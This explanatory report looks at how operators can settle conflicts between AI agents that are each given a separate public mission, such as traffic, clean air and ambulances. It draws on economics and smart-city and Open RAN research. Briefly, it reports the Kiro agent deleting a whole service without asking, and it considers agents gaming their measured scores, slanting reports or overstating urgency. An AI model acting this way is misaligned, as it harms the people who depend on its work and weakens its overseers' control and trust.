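# Resolving conflicts among AI agents assigned separate public missions

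## What mission agents are and why they conflict

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works towards a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. Governments and firms already use agents for paperwork, software testing and customer service. A mission agent is an AI agent that pursues one public goal and has the tools to act on it. A government could, for example, assign one agent to keep traffic moving, another to clean the air and a third to get ambulances to patients sooner. The operator is the government or firm that runs the agents and answers for what they do. Faster traffic can mean dirtier air, and a street with fewer lanes can slow an ambulance, so the operator eventually has to decide how to settle such conflicts.

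### From one agent to several

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and plans again. An agent in charge of traffic signals might plan a longer green phase on a main road, send the new timing to the signal controller, read the queue lengths from road sensors, and revise the plan if the queue had only moved to the next junction. Two layers of software around the model make this possible. A harness turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and a scaffold connects the model to particular tools, files and services. A chatbot that answers one question about congestion has no such loop, so it would not count as an agent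 under this definition.

An agent that can act can interfere with other people's goals. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) retells a Financial Times story about Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to upgrade a software service. Kiro reportedly deleted the whole service to start over, without asking anyone, and the outage lasted 13 hours. The upgrade was a legitimate goal, but other people needed the service during those hours, and apparently nothing in the agent's task accounted for their needs.

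When there are several agents, both of the conflicting goals can belong to software. Reid and colleagues call a group of agents a multi-agent system if the agents can affect what one another do or know. Agents can do this through messages or through a file that they both read and write. Mission agents can also affect each other through a road. The transport agent's signal timings change the air that the clean-air agent measures. If the clean-air agent responds with, say, a lower speed limit, the traffic queues change in turn. Because studying each agent alone won't fully predict what the pair will do, Reid and colleagues want operators to govern the system as a whole.

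Two agents conflict when an action by one makes the other's mission harder to achieve. This can happen even when both agents are working correctly and neither has any information about the other.

### How far governments have got

The biggest numbers come from the US Defense Department, which opened an AI platform called GenAI.mil to its staff in December 2025. In spring 2026 the platform added Agent Designer, a Google tool that builds an agent from a description in ordinary language. An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that staff had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and had run about 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is about eleven sessions per agent, and probably fewer for the typical one, since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week. Most of this is staff work, such as drafting reports on lessons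 learned, describing images or going through financial data. The agents run on unclassified networks, and a person is supposed to review each draft.

By 26 June 2026, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (2026) had counted "hundreds of thousands of AI agents" and over 1.6 million users. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page, reports more than half a million agents, which the department's wording is compatible with but doesn't confirm. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) also gives a figure of about half a million, but for people who use the platform nearly every day.

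One American project comes closer to a team. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that a US Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles including network analysts and analytic support. Still, the members of a protection team have different jobs but presumably share one mission.

Singapore has been more cautious. *AI Agents* (2026), by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes a sandbox, or controlled trial, in which three government bodies and Google tested agents for about four months from August 2025. One agent checked government websites and found the dead pages and filler text that the testers had planted. Others tested chatbots for safety and guided people through applications for social assistance. The participants discussed using several agents to criticise and refine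 one another's output, but the agency calls that "still exploratory". GovInsider's *Clearing the air about agentic AI in government* describes a multi-agent prototype built by a data science team at GovTech, the government's technology agency. The agents analyse customer records together, and the team modelled them on officers with specialised tasks, some on the business side and some on the data side.

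Singapore also plans a registry of AI agents for its 150,000 public officers, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). A registry matters for resolving conflicts because an operator can hardly look for them among agents it doesn't know it has.

Elsewhere, the agents mostly deal directly with citizens. Parazzoli and Monge (2026) report in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* that Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out government services through a chat interface and that Abu Dhabi's TAMM is building a conversational interface for procedures that involve several agencies.

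The agents in these deployments help one official, serve one applicant or divide up one job, so none of them have opposed missions. GovTech's explainer *AI agents explained* (2026) describes something closer to a mission agent. Its hypothetical system detects congestion and retimes traffic lights across the city without human intervention, but the example includes no clean-air agent with a conflicting mission. Researchers have deliberately given agents incompatible tasks in an experiment.

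The private sector doesn't seem to be far ahead. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 agents were rarely designed to coordinate with one another. Firms had many agents but weren't connecting them across business functions. When a customer-facing system contained several agents, often only one was active at a time, and it passed the whole case to the next. Coding tools were an exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

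Agents can also come into conflict without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues note that office agents working for different people in one organisation may meet through the documents, calendars and codebases they share. With hundreds of thousands of separately built agents, many such encounters are possible. In *Governing with agentic AI*, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) thinks that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

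### One operator, or several agencies under shared rules

Who can settle a conflict depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum of common governance that binds any two interacting agents:

| Tier | Who governs | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Set or change any agent's objectives and permissions |
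| Federated governance | Several organisations, under rules they have agreed on | Control its own agents, and rely on the shared rules for the rest |
| Open environments | No central authority; standards are voluntary | Control its own agents, and verify or distrust the rest |

A city that runs a transport agent, a clean-air agent and an ambulance agent is in the singular tier. If the city ran only the transport agent, while a regional regulator ran the clean-air agent and a hospital trust ran the ambulance agent, none of the three bodies could simply overrule the others, so the case would be federated. An operator can also leave the singular tier unintentionally. Reid and colleagues warn that this happens to a system meant for human customers as soon as a customer sends an agent instead, and Parazzoli and Monge describe citizens who already use chatbots to deal with government procedures.

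Separate missions fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Reid and colleagues treat agents under one operator as cooperating, so the failures they discuss there are misunderstandings and errors that spread from one agent to the next. They introduce misaligned incentives at the federated tier, where other organisations are involved. An operator that assigns separate missions creates some of that misalignment among its own agents. It can still overrule any agent or rewrite any mission, which is a real advantage over the federated case, but that power doesn't help it decide which mission should give way.

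### Where conflicts come from

Conflicts between agents have at least three sources, and they call for different remedies.

Agents sometimes work from different information about the same facts. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as plain text and leaves out the departure city. The booking agent makes its usual assumption, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Both agents had the same goal. A form with a required field for the departure airport would have stopped the booking until someone filled it in. Such failures seem to be common. Cemri and colleagues, whose work Reid and colleagues cite, traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination. That category includes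 agents that withheld information or failed to ask for clarification, as well as some that drifted off the task.

Agents with unrelated goals can also conflict when they need the same scarce resource, such as computing power. "We don't have the capacity," Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026, as Harper reported. An agent that analyses financial data and an agent that describes images conflict only when there is not enough computing time for both. Officials' attention can also run short. Parazzoli and Monge expect that when agents file applications and appeals at machine speed, whoever has the most effective agent will get the most out of the administration. Increasing the supply of a resource or using less of it resolves such conflicts. Stanley, for example, wants models no bigger than their task requires.

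The remaining conflicts arise because the goals themselves are opposed, so progress on one mission sets back the other even when both agents have the same facts and enough resources. For example, a road that carries more fuel-burning vehicles will tend to have more exhaust over it. Giving the two agents a shared database or a bigger budget won't change this. A new option, such as a fleet of electric vans, might change it, but until one is available the operator has to give up some of one goal for the other.

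Real cases mix these sources of conflict. A street, for example, has limited space that several missions want for different purposes. So it makes sense to check the agents' information first, since that usually takes little effort, then to ask whether more of the resource would help, and only then to treat what remains as a clash of goals. An operator that skips the first step may negotiate a compromise when correcting a data error would have resolved the conflict.

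### The corridor example

In an invented example, a city must pick one of four road plans for a busy corridor. It runs three mission agents, one each for transport, clean air and ambulances. Each plan has a score from 0 to 100 for each mission.

| Plan | Transport | Clean air | Ambulances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 100 | 35 | 60 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| R | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| S | 40 | 45 | 95 |
| Fallback (no agreement) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

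A score measures how well a plan serves one mission, and higher is better. Scores in the same column can be compared directly, so for transport, P beats Q by 30 points and Q beats R by 8. Scores in the same row are harder to compare because they measure different goods. Adding P's 60 for ambulances to its 35 for clean air treats a point of ambulance speed as equal to a point of clean air, which is already a judgement about what matters.

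The last row is the fallback, which is what each mission gets if the agents reach no agreement, perhaps because the road then stays as it is. Every plan gives all three missions more than the fallback score of 30, but the gains are unequal. P raises transport 70 points above the fallback and clean air only 5, while S raises ambulances by 65 and transport by 10.

All four plans are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other option helps one mission without hurting another. P scores highest on transport, R on clean air, and S on ambulances, so switching away from any of them hurts that mission. Q doesn't score highest on any mission, but it is also efficient because switching to P lowers clean air by 25 points, switching to R lowers transport by 8, and switching to S lowers transport by 30 and clean air by 15. The fallback isn't efficient, because all four plans improve on it for every mission.

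Evidence can therefore rule out the fallback, and better evidence might rule out more. If a new survey cut R's scores for clean air and ambulances from 62 to 60, Q would match R on both and beat it on transport, and the city could drop R without hurting any mission. The current scores don't let the city drop any of the remaining options this way. Even if all three agents accepted every number in the table, the transport agent would still rank P first, the clean-air agent R and the ambulance agent S. More evidence of the same kind won't end this disagreement, because it isn't about the facts. The city needs some other basis for choosing, whether a limit, a ranking, a formula, a bargain or an official's decision.

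The operator has two problems. One is settling disagreements of this kind, which the operator can see because the agents rank the plans differently. The other is noticing harm from a plan that all the agents favor. The table has no column for people who live on the side streets, and the city may have no air sensors there. Suppose a routing change sent through-traffic past their houses. Journey times would fall, the measured air would improve, and ambulances would have a clearer road, so all three scores would rise. This would be a harmful shortcut, an action that raises an agent's measured score while breaking a rule or harming someone the score does not count. Because the change makes no mission harder to achieve, there would be no conflict to detect, and even a perfect method for settling conflicts would not prevent it.

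## Choosing between several agents and one agent with several goals

An operator with several missions can give each one its own agent, or give them all to one agent and let it weigh them. In the corridor example, a single agent would read the whole table of scores and recommend one plan, so the city would have no conflict between agents to settle. The missions would be just as opposed, but one model would weigh them internally, where officials might not notice. An agent that added up the three scores would recommend P, with 195 points to Q's 190, but one that counted each point of clean air as 1.25 points would recommend Q.

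Economists and legal scholars have studied for decades whether to give one person or agency several goals or divide the goals among several. Their answers depend on assumptions about people, only some of which hold for AI agents.

### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator

A court expects the defence lawyer to argue for the defendant and the prosecutor to argue against. Governments do something similar when they set up separate ministries for industry and the environment. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain such arrangements as a way to get people to look for information they would otherwise not look for. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives an early version of their model that is simple enough to work through by hand.

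Suppose a city can widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. The city widens the road if its only evidence is that widening would cut delays, and narrows it if its only evidence is that narrowing would clean the air. If it has both kinds of evidence or neither, it leaves the road alone. Because the city finds it hard to say in advance what good evidence would look like, it pays its investigator according to the decision, much as a client pays a lawyer for winning a case.

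An investigator who finds both kinds of evidence has done the most useful work possible. But the findings cancel each other out, so the road stays as it is and the investigator earns the same as if they had found nothing.

Let each search cost the investigator 3 and succeed one time in four. The city pays a prize if it changes the road and nothing if it doesn't, and it can't fine anyone. The investigator's expected profit then depends on the size of the prize:

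| Searches | Chance that the road changes | Cost of searching | Profit with a prize of 16 | Profit with a prize of 24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One side | 1/4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Both sides | 3/8 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

With a prize of 16, the investigator searches one side and stops. The city must offer 24 to make the second search worthwhile, so it expects to pay 3/8 of 24, or 9, for searches that cost only 6.

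The city could instead hire two partisans, paying one 16 if it widens the road and the other 16 if it narrows it. Each is paid when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 3 times in 16. Each therefore expects to earn 3, which just covers the cost of searching, and the city gets the same evidence for an expected total of 6.

If a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, a partisan needs a prize of K/(x(1 − x)) and a neutral investigator needs K/(x(1 − 2x)). The neutral investigator's prize grows without limit as x approaches one half. Above one half, no prize will persuade one person to do both searches, because a second finding is more likely to cancel the first than to win the prize by itself.

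The saving depends heavily on what the city can pay for. If it could pay 12 for each piece of evidence, a neutral investigator would search both sides for an expected payment of 6, and Tirole notes that one investigator would then do as well as two. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, lets pay depend on the information as well as the decision and still finds partisans cheaper than impartial experts, so the question isn't settled.

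Partisans also hide evidence. An advocate for widening the road who finds evidence for narrowing it has no reason to share that evidence. The city may then leave the road alone when it should have narrowed it, because the advocate for widening concealed the evidence and the advocate for narrowing found none. A neutral investigator who finds both kinds of evidence, and can conceal either, may suppress one to get a decision through and look busy, so the city changes the road too often.

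*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) shows, in a model with two rounds of searching, that advocates cost more when the search takes time. Once one advocate has found evidence in the first round, the other can at best force a draw, and will give up unless the city pays for draws. But the city then also pays for draws that took no work. Suppose evidence exists for each side with probability one half, and each round of searching costs an advocate 3 and finds existing evidence half the time. By the paper's formulas, the city must pay each advocate 18 for a draw and 36 for a win. It can expect to pay the two a total of 36 for searches that cost them 10.50 on average.

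Beniers and colleagues suggest letting the advocates work one after the other, as when a spending ministry argues for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The city can set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first found. With one round each, this removes the overpayment, but less searching is done for each side. More rounds would slow the decision.

### Why the goal that is hard to measure suffers

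People with several goals can also neglect one because it is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The tests cover basic skills, and critics of such pay expect teachers to neglect what the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In their model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a rate on each of several noisy measures of performance. In the main case, the worker's burden depends only on the total attention spent, so a higher rate on one task pulls attention away from the rest. Therefore, the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when a good measure of one task exists.

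Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. They find that each task should belong to one worker, with the easily measured tasks going to one and the rest to the other. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives without causing the other tasks to be neglected. By the same reasoning, the corridor's three missions might need only two agents. Road sensors and dispatch records measure traffic and ambulance times fairly well, so those two missions could share an agent, while clean air would need its own if the city had few air sensors.

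*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the same reasoning to US federal agencies. Biber expects an agency to underperform on a hard-to-measure goal that interferes with an easily measured one, even if the staff want exactly what Congress wants. His main case is the Forest Service, which began with watersheds and timber. Congress added wildlife and recreation to its duties in 1960 and strengthened such duties in 1976. But the service judged its field staff by timber quotas and kept raising timber production into the 1980s. Biologists had been warning since the 1970s that logging endangered the spotted owl, but the service was slow to collect information about the bird.

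The case doesn't isolate the effect of measurement, because members of Congress were also pressing for more timber and timber sales supplied part of the service's budget. Biber acknowledges both, and stresses that most of the staff were foresters with a professional interest in timber.

Congress has sometimes split an agency for this kind of reason. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and overseen its safety, and gave safety regulation to a separate body. Biber thinks this remedy has limited uses, because many goals compete for the same space. He says separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on one piece of land would be "just plain silly". They would have to coordinate constantly, and any agency set up to coordinate them would itself have conflicting goals.

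The same difficulty arises on a busy road, where an arbiter choosing between the proposals of three mission agents has to weigh transport, clean air and ambulances against each other, just as a single agent would. Splitting the missions may still give the arbiter better information.

A middle course is to let one agency make the decision and a second comment on it or, in a stronger version, block it. Biber expects the stronger version to protect a neglected goal better, but also to cause more disputes and litigation. For a city, this could mean one planning agent for all three missions and a separate clean-air agent that reviews its plans.

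### When separate divisions need a centre

If the missions go to separate agents, the agents still have to coordinate their actions. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, thought its divisions could do much of this by talking to each other. In 1923 he set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while the division managers kept their authority. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that coordination needs a hierarchy.

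*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) examines when managers should decide separately and when headquarters should decide for them. The model firm has two divisions, with one decision to make for each. Each decision should suit local conditions, which only that division's manager knows, and should also be close to the other decision. The managers either talk to each other and then decide separately, or report to headquarters, which decides for both. Each manager favours their own division's profits, nobody can check what the managers say, and headquarters can't commit in advance to how it will use their reports.

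Managers distort their reports in both arrangements. Suppose two neighbouring junctions work best on similar signal cycles, but one district wants 80 seconds and the other wants 100. If headquarters averages their reports, the second district gets 90 seconds when both are honest, but 100 if it reports 120 and the first district stays honest. Headquarters learns to discount such reports.

Alonso and colleagues find that headquarters doesn't necessarily do better than division managers when their decisions have a greater need to match. Managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters cares about the whole firm, including their own division. But as matching becomes more important, managers exaggerate more to headquarters because they expect it to impose a compromise. Managers who decide for themselves become more willing to listen to each other, because a mismatch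 would hurt them too. If the two divisions are alike and their managers' interests are close enough, leaving the decisions with the managers always works better than giving them to headquarters, even when coordination is extremely important.

Mission agents are unlikely to have close interests, since the operator has deliberately given them different ones. Even when interests are close, a firm's divisions shouldn't necessarily make the decisions. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) shows that a central office can adapt to local conditions better than the divisions can, even when conflicts of interest are negligible and the divisions know more.

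The corridor is also hard to leave to separate agents because the city picks one plan for the whole road, and no part of it belongs to the transport agent alone. Separate agents could each set the signals at different junctions, but with a single plan they can only advise, bargain or submit to an arbiter.

### What carries over to AI agents

The advocates model depends partly on most people disliking work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that designers can, at least in principle, give AI agents goals that leave no reason to shirk. An operator still pays for the computing but doesn't have to offer a prize to get a second search. So the saving in the road example, from 9 to 6, mostly disappears.

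The problem of cancelling evidence can remain even when the investigator doesn't mind the work. If searching takes no effort in Tirole's formulas and each search succeeds 60% of the time, an investigator who looks at one side gets a change to the road 60% of the time, while one who looks at both sides gets it only 48% of the time. If a developer trained an AI agent by rewarding it whenever the city adopted a change, the agent could learn to look at only one side, even though looking at the other took no effort.

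The operator could split the job between two partisan agents, or it could stop rewarding adoption. An AI agent's searches can leave a log, so it may be easier to reward an agent for the evidence itself than to reward a human lawyer that way. Someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was good.

Neglect of the poorly measured goal probably carries over better to AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't depend on the worker being risk-averse, and an agent's time and computing are limited, much as a worker's attention is. Hadfield and Koh compare designing a reward for an AI agent to writing an incomplete contract, because the designer can't spell out everything that matters. Some of Biber's other causes of neglect don't apply. An AI agent has no profession to be loyal to, and an operator can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, whereas the Forest Service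 took years to change direction.

A separate clean-air agent with three bad sensors will still pursue good readings from those sensors. For a human in that job, Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend weak incentives. The closest equivalent for an AI agent may be to describe the mission in words and avoid training the agent on the readings.

The theory of divisions and headquarters assumes that the divisions have private information. A single operator can remove much of that privacy by giving every agent the same data. The operator can also fix in code how an arbiter will use the agents' reports, a commitment that the model's headquarters can't make. A single agent that reads every sensor directly doesn't need reports. Separate agents can still slant their reports where the data can't be pooled, for instance if only the ambulance agent may see patients' records.

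It is less clear whether a model told to argue for one mission will keep doing so. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved as if they had consistent preferences, and other researchers who dispute whether those preferences are stable or easy to steer. Hadfield and Koh also warn that copies of one model may make correlated mistakes, so three agents may not provide three independent opinions. Several agents also give officials more to supervise. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of multi-agent systems.

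Experiments would be a better guide than analogies with ministries, but in December 2025 Hadfield and Koh wrote that there were few evaluations of how AI agents perform in multi-agent systems of any kind. An operator could run the most relevant comparison itself by testing one model, with the same data and computing budget, as a single agent with three missions and as three agents with one mission each. It would then score both set-ups on all three missions, using better measurements than the agents had.

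### When to split the missions

One agent is better if the operator has already decided how much each mission counts, can measure all of them about equally well, and can put the relevant data in one place. A decision that can't be divided, such as the corridor plan, also favours giving one agent the final choice. The operator should then ask the agent to state how much weight it gives each mission, so that officials can see whether a small change in the weights would produce a different plan.

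Separate agents make more sense if one mission is much harder to measure than the others, or if the operator can judge the final decision but not how thoroughly an agent searched. They also suit an operator that hasn't decided how to weight the missions and wants officials to see the strongest case for each. The less the agents' actions affect one another, the less coordination the split requires.

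The corridor case gives some reason for each design. The city must adopt a single plan, but it may have few air sensors, and nobody has said what a point of clean air is worth. The city could have separate agents argue for each mission, perhaps in turn so that each can answer the one before, and have one arbiter choose the plan. Letting each agent act on the road independently would be harder to justify.

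## Finding conflicts, and what happens when they are missed

An operator of separate agents has to find out which of their actions conflict, preferably before the actions take effect. It can list what each agent can change, make the agents declare their plans, test the plans together in simulation, and watch for agents that keep undoing each other's work. Engineers have tried versions of these methods on city services and mobile phone networks, where separately built programs control the same equipment. Most of those programs are much simpler than agents built on language models, but they interfere with each other for similar reasons.

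### Listing what each agent can change

The list needs to show which settings each agent can change and which measures it tries to improve. The operator then adds what it knows about which settings affect which measures. Two agents may conflict when one controls a setting that affects a measure the other is trying to improve.

Mobile networks have a well-developed version of this. Under a set of standards called Open RAN, a phone company can run control applications from several vendors on one network. One application may turn a transmitter's power down to save energy while another turns it up to improve coverage. The O-RAN Alliance, which publishes the standards, divides such conflicts into three kinds:

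| Kind | In a mobile network | On a city road |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications send different commands to one setting | The transport agent wants a signal green and the clean-air agent wants it red |
| Indirect | One application changes a setting that affects another's measure | The clean-air agent lowers the speed limit, and ambulances arrive later |
| Implicit | Applications interfere through a link that isn't obvious from their settings and measures | Two diversions, each harmless alone, together block the street outside a hospital |

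*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls the official definitions unclear, especially on the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts. Researchers use "implicit" in several ways. In *ZODIAC* (2026), Fang, Hong and colleagues describe a typical implicit conflict as one where each application respects its own limits but together they exceed a hidden limit of the system. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) uses the term for cases where one application's setting alters another's, as when a change of bandwidth alters how the network divides its capacity.

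The definitions of indirect and implicit conflict in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) are probably the most useful to an operator. The network keeps a catalogue of known links between settings and measures. When a change harms another application's measure, the conflict is indirect if the catalogue contains the link responsible and implicit if it doesn't. An implicit conflict therefore means the catalogue is missing a link, which the operator can add.

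Running one agent at a time will uncover many of the links. *CityGuard* (Ma, Preum and Stankovic, 2017) did this with ten city services in a simulation of half of Manhattan, using real traffic counts. It ran each service alone at 20 locations and counted a nearby street as affected if conditions there changed by more than 5%. The effects reached 2.3 blocks on average, from 0.8 blocks for noise control to 5.6 for a service that closes roads around accidents.

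One of the ten services limits traffic when the air is bad. It cut carbon monoxide from 11.74 to 7.8 milligrams per lane, but increased the wait for emergency vehicles from 9.5 to 15 seconds. Ambulance delays therefore belong on the list of things the service can change, even though it doesn't control ambulances.

*Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) describes how to build the list automatically. Software learns from network data how the applications, settings and measures interact, draws the links as a graph, and searches the graph for the three kinds of conflict. The software can then alert the operator. Links learned from data still need checking, since traffic and pollution may both rise at rush hour for reasons unrelated to an agent's latest change.

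### Declaring actions in a shared register

A list shows which agents could conflict, but not which are about to. For that, agents can declare each action in a shared register before taking it. Ma, Preum and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of Runtime Conflicts among Services in Smart Cities*, propose that each declaration contain:

- the service that is acting, the device it wants to use, and the location
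- the effects it expects
- the start time and duration
- how important the action is, and whether it is essential or optional
- anything that has to happen first

Suppose the transport agent declares that it will hold a signal green for ten minutes from 8:00, and the clean-air agent declares that it will turn the same signal red every two minutes from 8:05. A simple program can detect that the requests involve the same device at overlapping times, and then compare them.

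Ma and colleagues also estimated how often city services would conflict. They used 61 days of sensor data from Aarhus, Denmark, to work out when each of eight hypothetical services would have acted. Nine of the 28 possible pairs conflicted. Within those pairs, a service's actions clashed with the other's about 60% of the time on average. The highest figure, 89%, was for adaptive traffic lights against air pollution control. Because the services were hypothetical, the percentages are weak evidence about any real city. A more general finding is that rules fixed in advance could have resolved only a minority of the conflicts, because most depended on conditions on the day. For instance, one service discouraged driving in bad weather while another sent many taxis to a concert.

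Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, tested a register on real radio equipment with five phones. One application divided the network's capacity among three groups of users, and another guaranteed one phone in each group 40% of the total. Both wrote their requests to a shared log, and a detector compared them. In 17 minutes, the detector recorded 147 direct conflicts, in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its group's share, and 49 indirect conflicts, in which the guarantees added up to more than the network's total capacity.

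These counts mostly reflect how the researchers set up the test. No group could get more than 39% of the capacity, so a 40% guarantee always exceeded that limit, and three such guarantees always added up to 120%. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The test shows that a log of requests is enough to catch incompatible commands on working equipment, but not how often such commands would occur in normal use. Sinha and colleagues didn't measure the effect on service, so it's also unclear whether phone users would notice.

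A register is useful only if agents can't bypass it. CityGuard sits between the services and the equipment, so it can check a command before a traffic light receives it. An operator can also copy the device and requested value from the command into the register, so the agent fills in only what the command doesn't contain, such as the expected effects. The importance field needs particular care, because an agent with one mission has a strong incentive to call its own actions urgent.

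### Testing the combined effect in simulation

Some actions look compatible in the register but cause harm together. Ma and colleagues give the example of a traffic service that diverts cars past homes near a chemical factory. Carbon monoxide from either the cars or the factory alone stays within the safe limit, but their combined emissions exceed it.

CityGuard looks for such cases by simulating actions before they happen. It first simulates each action alone and stops any that would break a city requirement. Next it compares actions that use the same device. Finally it simulates the actions together and checks the result against the requirements again. At all 20 locations in the simulated city, conflicts through the environment were more common than conflicts over a device, so an operator that compared only commands would have missed a large share of the conflicts.

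Device conflicts were frequent too. The congestion service acted 42,048 times in a simulated hour, and 31,312 of those actions (74%) conflicted with the air pollution service. Eight of the ten services, each running alone, raised the average wait for emergency vehicles above the city's limit of 10 seconds. The accident service had the longest wait, at 19.3 seconds, which CityGuard reduced to 9.6. With CityGuard, the air pollution service kept its benefit, with carbon monoxide at 7.6 milligrams per lane, and emergency vehicles waited 10 seconds. In that case, blocking a few harmful actions was enough, with little loss to either mission.

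CityGuard checks actions against the city's requirements as well as against each other, so it can also stop an action that suits every service. If the corridor city had a noise limit for residential streets, that limit would count against a diversion through the side streets even though the diversion raised all three agents' scores. This would work only if the city had written the limit and its simulator covered those streets.

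CityGuard settles most conflicts with a fixed ranking of services, which can create new problems. *CityResolver*, by Ma, Stankovic and Feng, describes a system that produces several possible resolutions, simulates each one, and shows an official how far each would violate the city's requirements. The official can choose one or set a rule for choosing automatically. The system finds the candidates by giving each action a weight and looking for the set with the highest total weight that contains no contradictory pair. In one example, a traffic service wants seven green signals along an avenue, and an emergency service wants three on a street that crosses it. The best-scoring option refuses the traffic service only at the crossing and grants everything else.

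Ma and colleagues compared the two systems in five simulated conflicts and counted the requirements that each outcome violated:

| Services in conflict | No control | CityGuard | CityResolver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic, emergency | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Traffic, emergency, accident | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| Traffic, parking, events | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Two air services, noise, events | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Emergency, accident, repairs, pedestrians, noise | 39 | 32 | 4 |

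In the conflict between traffic and emergency services, CityGuard favoured the emergency service and cut emergency vehicles' waiting time from 21 seconds to 6.7. But carbon monoxide rose from 53 to 68 milligrams, which was worse than with no control. CityResolver's choice left emergency vehicles waiting 9.8 seconds, still within the limit, and reduced carbon monoxide to 40 milligrams. These results come from the designers' own simulator. Also, in a count of violations, a slight excess of noise counts the same as a trapped ambulance.

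How an operator measures a violation can also change which option looks best. Suppose the noise limit is 50 decibels. One option keeps noise between 50 and 100 decibels for 12 minutes, and another pushes it above 100 for two minutes. The first option has a lower peak, but its violation lasts longer. CityResolver can report the peak, the share of time over the limit, and the total excess, and Ma and colleagues recommend looking at more than one of these measures.

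Someone also has to turn the city's rules into a form a program can check. Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities*, collected 1,000 requirements from over 70 cities. About half concerned a total, an average or a similar figure for an area, so a limit on each sensor couldn't express them. They designed a formal language that could express 95% of the requirements, compared with 18.4% for an existing one. They estimated that checking New York's rule against idling vehicles near schools would still take about 40,000 streams of data.

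Simulation can also miss conflicts. CityGuard assumes that drivers follow the instructions they get, and it doesn't have access to a service's internal safety rules. Vendors may also never have run their products together, so the operator has no data on the combination. Fang and colleagues try to solve this problem with ZODIAC, a system that uses data from each application running alone. It learns how each application behaves and how the network responds, then searches for the conditions in which the two would clash most severely. Its ranking of conditions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the true ranking, against 0.34 at most for other search methods. That is accurate enough to help engineers choose which situations to test, but they still need to run the tests.

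Researchers have also begun to use language models for this work. In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one agent to screen applications before deployment and another to diagnose why a deployment missed its targets. They added two kinds of conflict to the usual three: goals that no set of applications can meet together, and rival policies that share one running copy of an application. On ten test cases, the system met all targets 28.6% more often than earlier methods. With a weaker model, adding the diagnosing agent raised the number of successful cases by half and cut deployment attempts by about a third.

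The diagnosing agent learns from failed deployments, which is acceptable on a test network but not on a road that ambulances use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in stages, from simulation to deployment, so that the possible harm grows only as evidence accumulates. They also note that an agent built on a language model may act differently when the same situation recurs. A single successful simulation is therefore weak evidence, so the operator should run each scenario many times.

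### Watching for actions that agents undo

Conflicts that these checks miss can still have visible effects. The most obvious is a measure that crosses a limit, but *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* points out that an operator that waits for this detects the conflict only after it has done damage. A setting that keeps changing back and forth may give an earlier warning, because it can mean that two agents are undoing each other's work.

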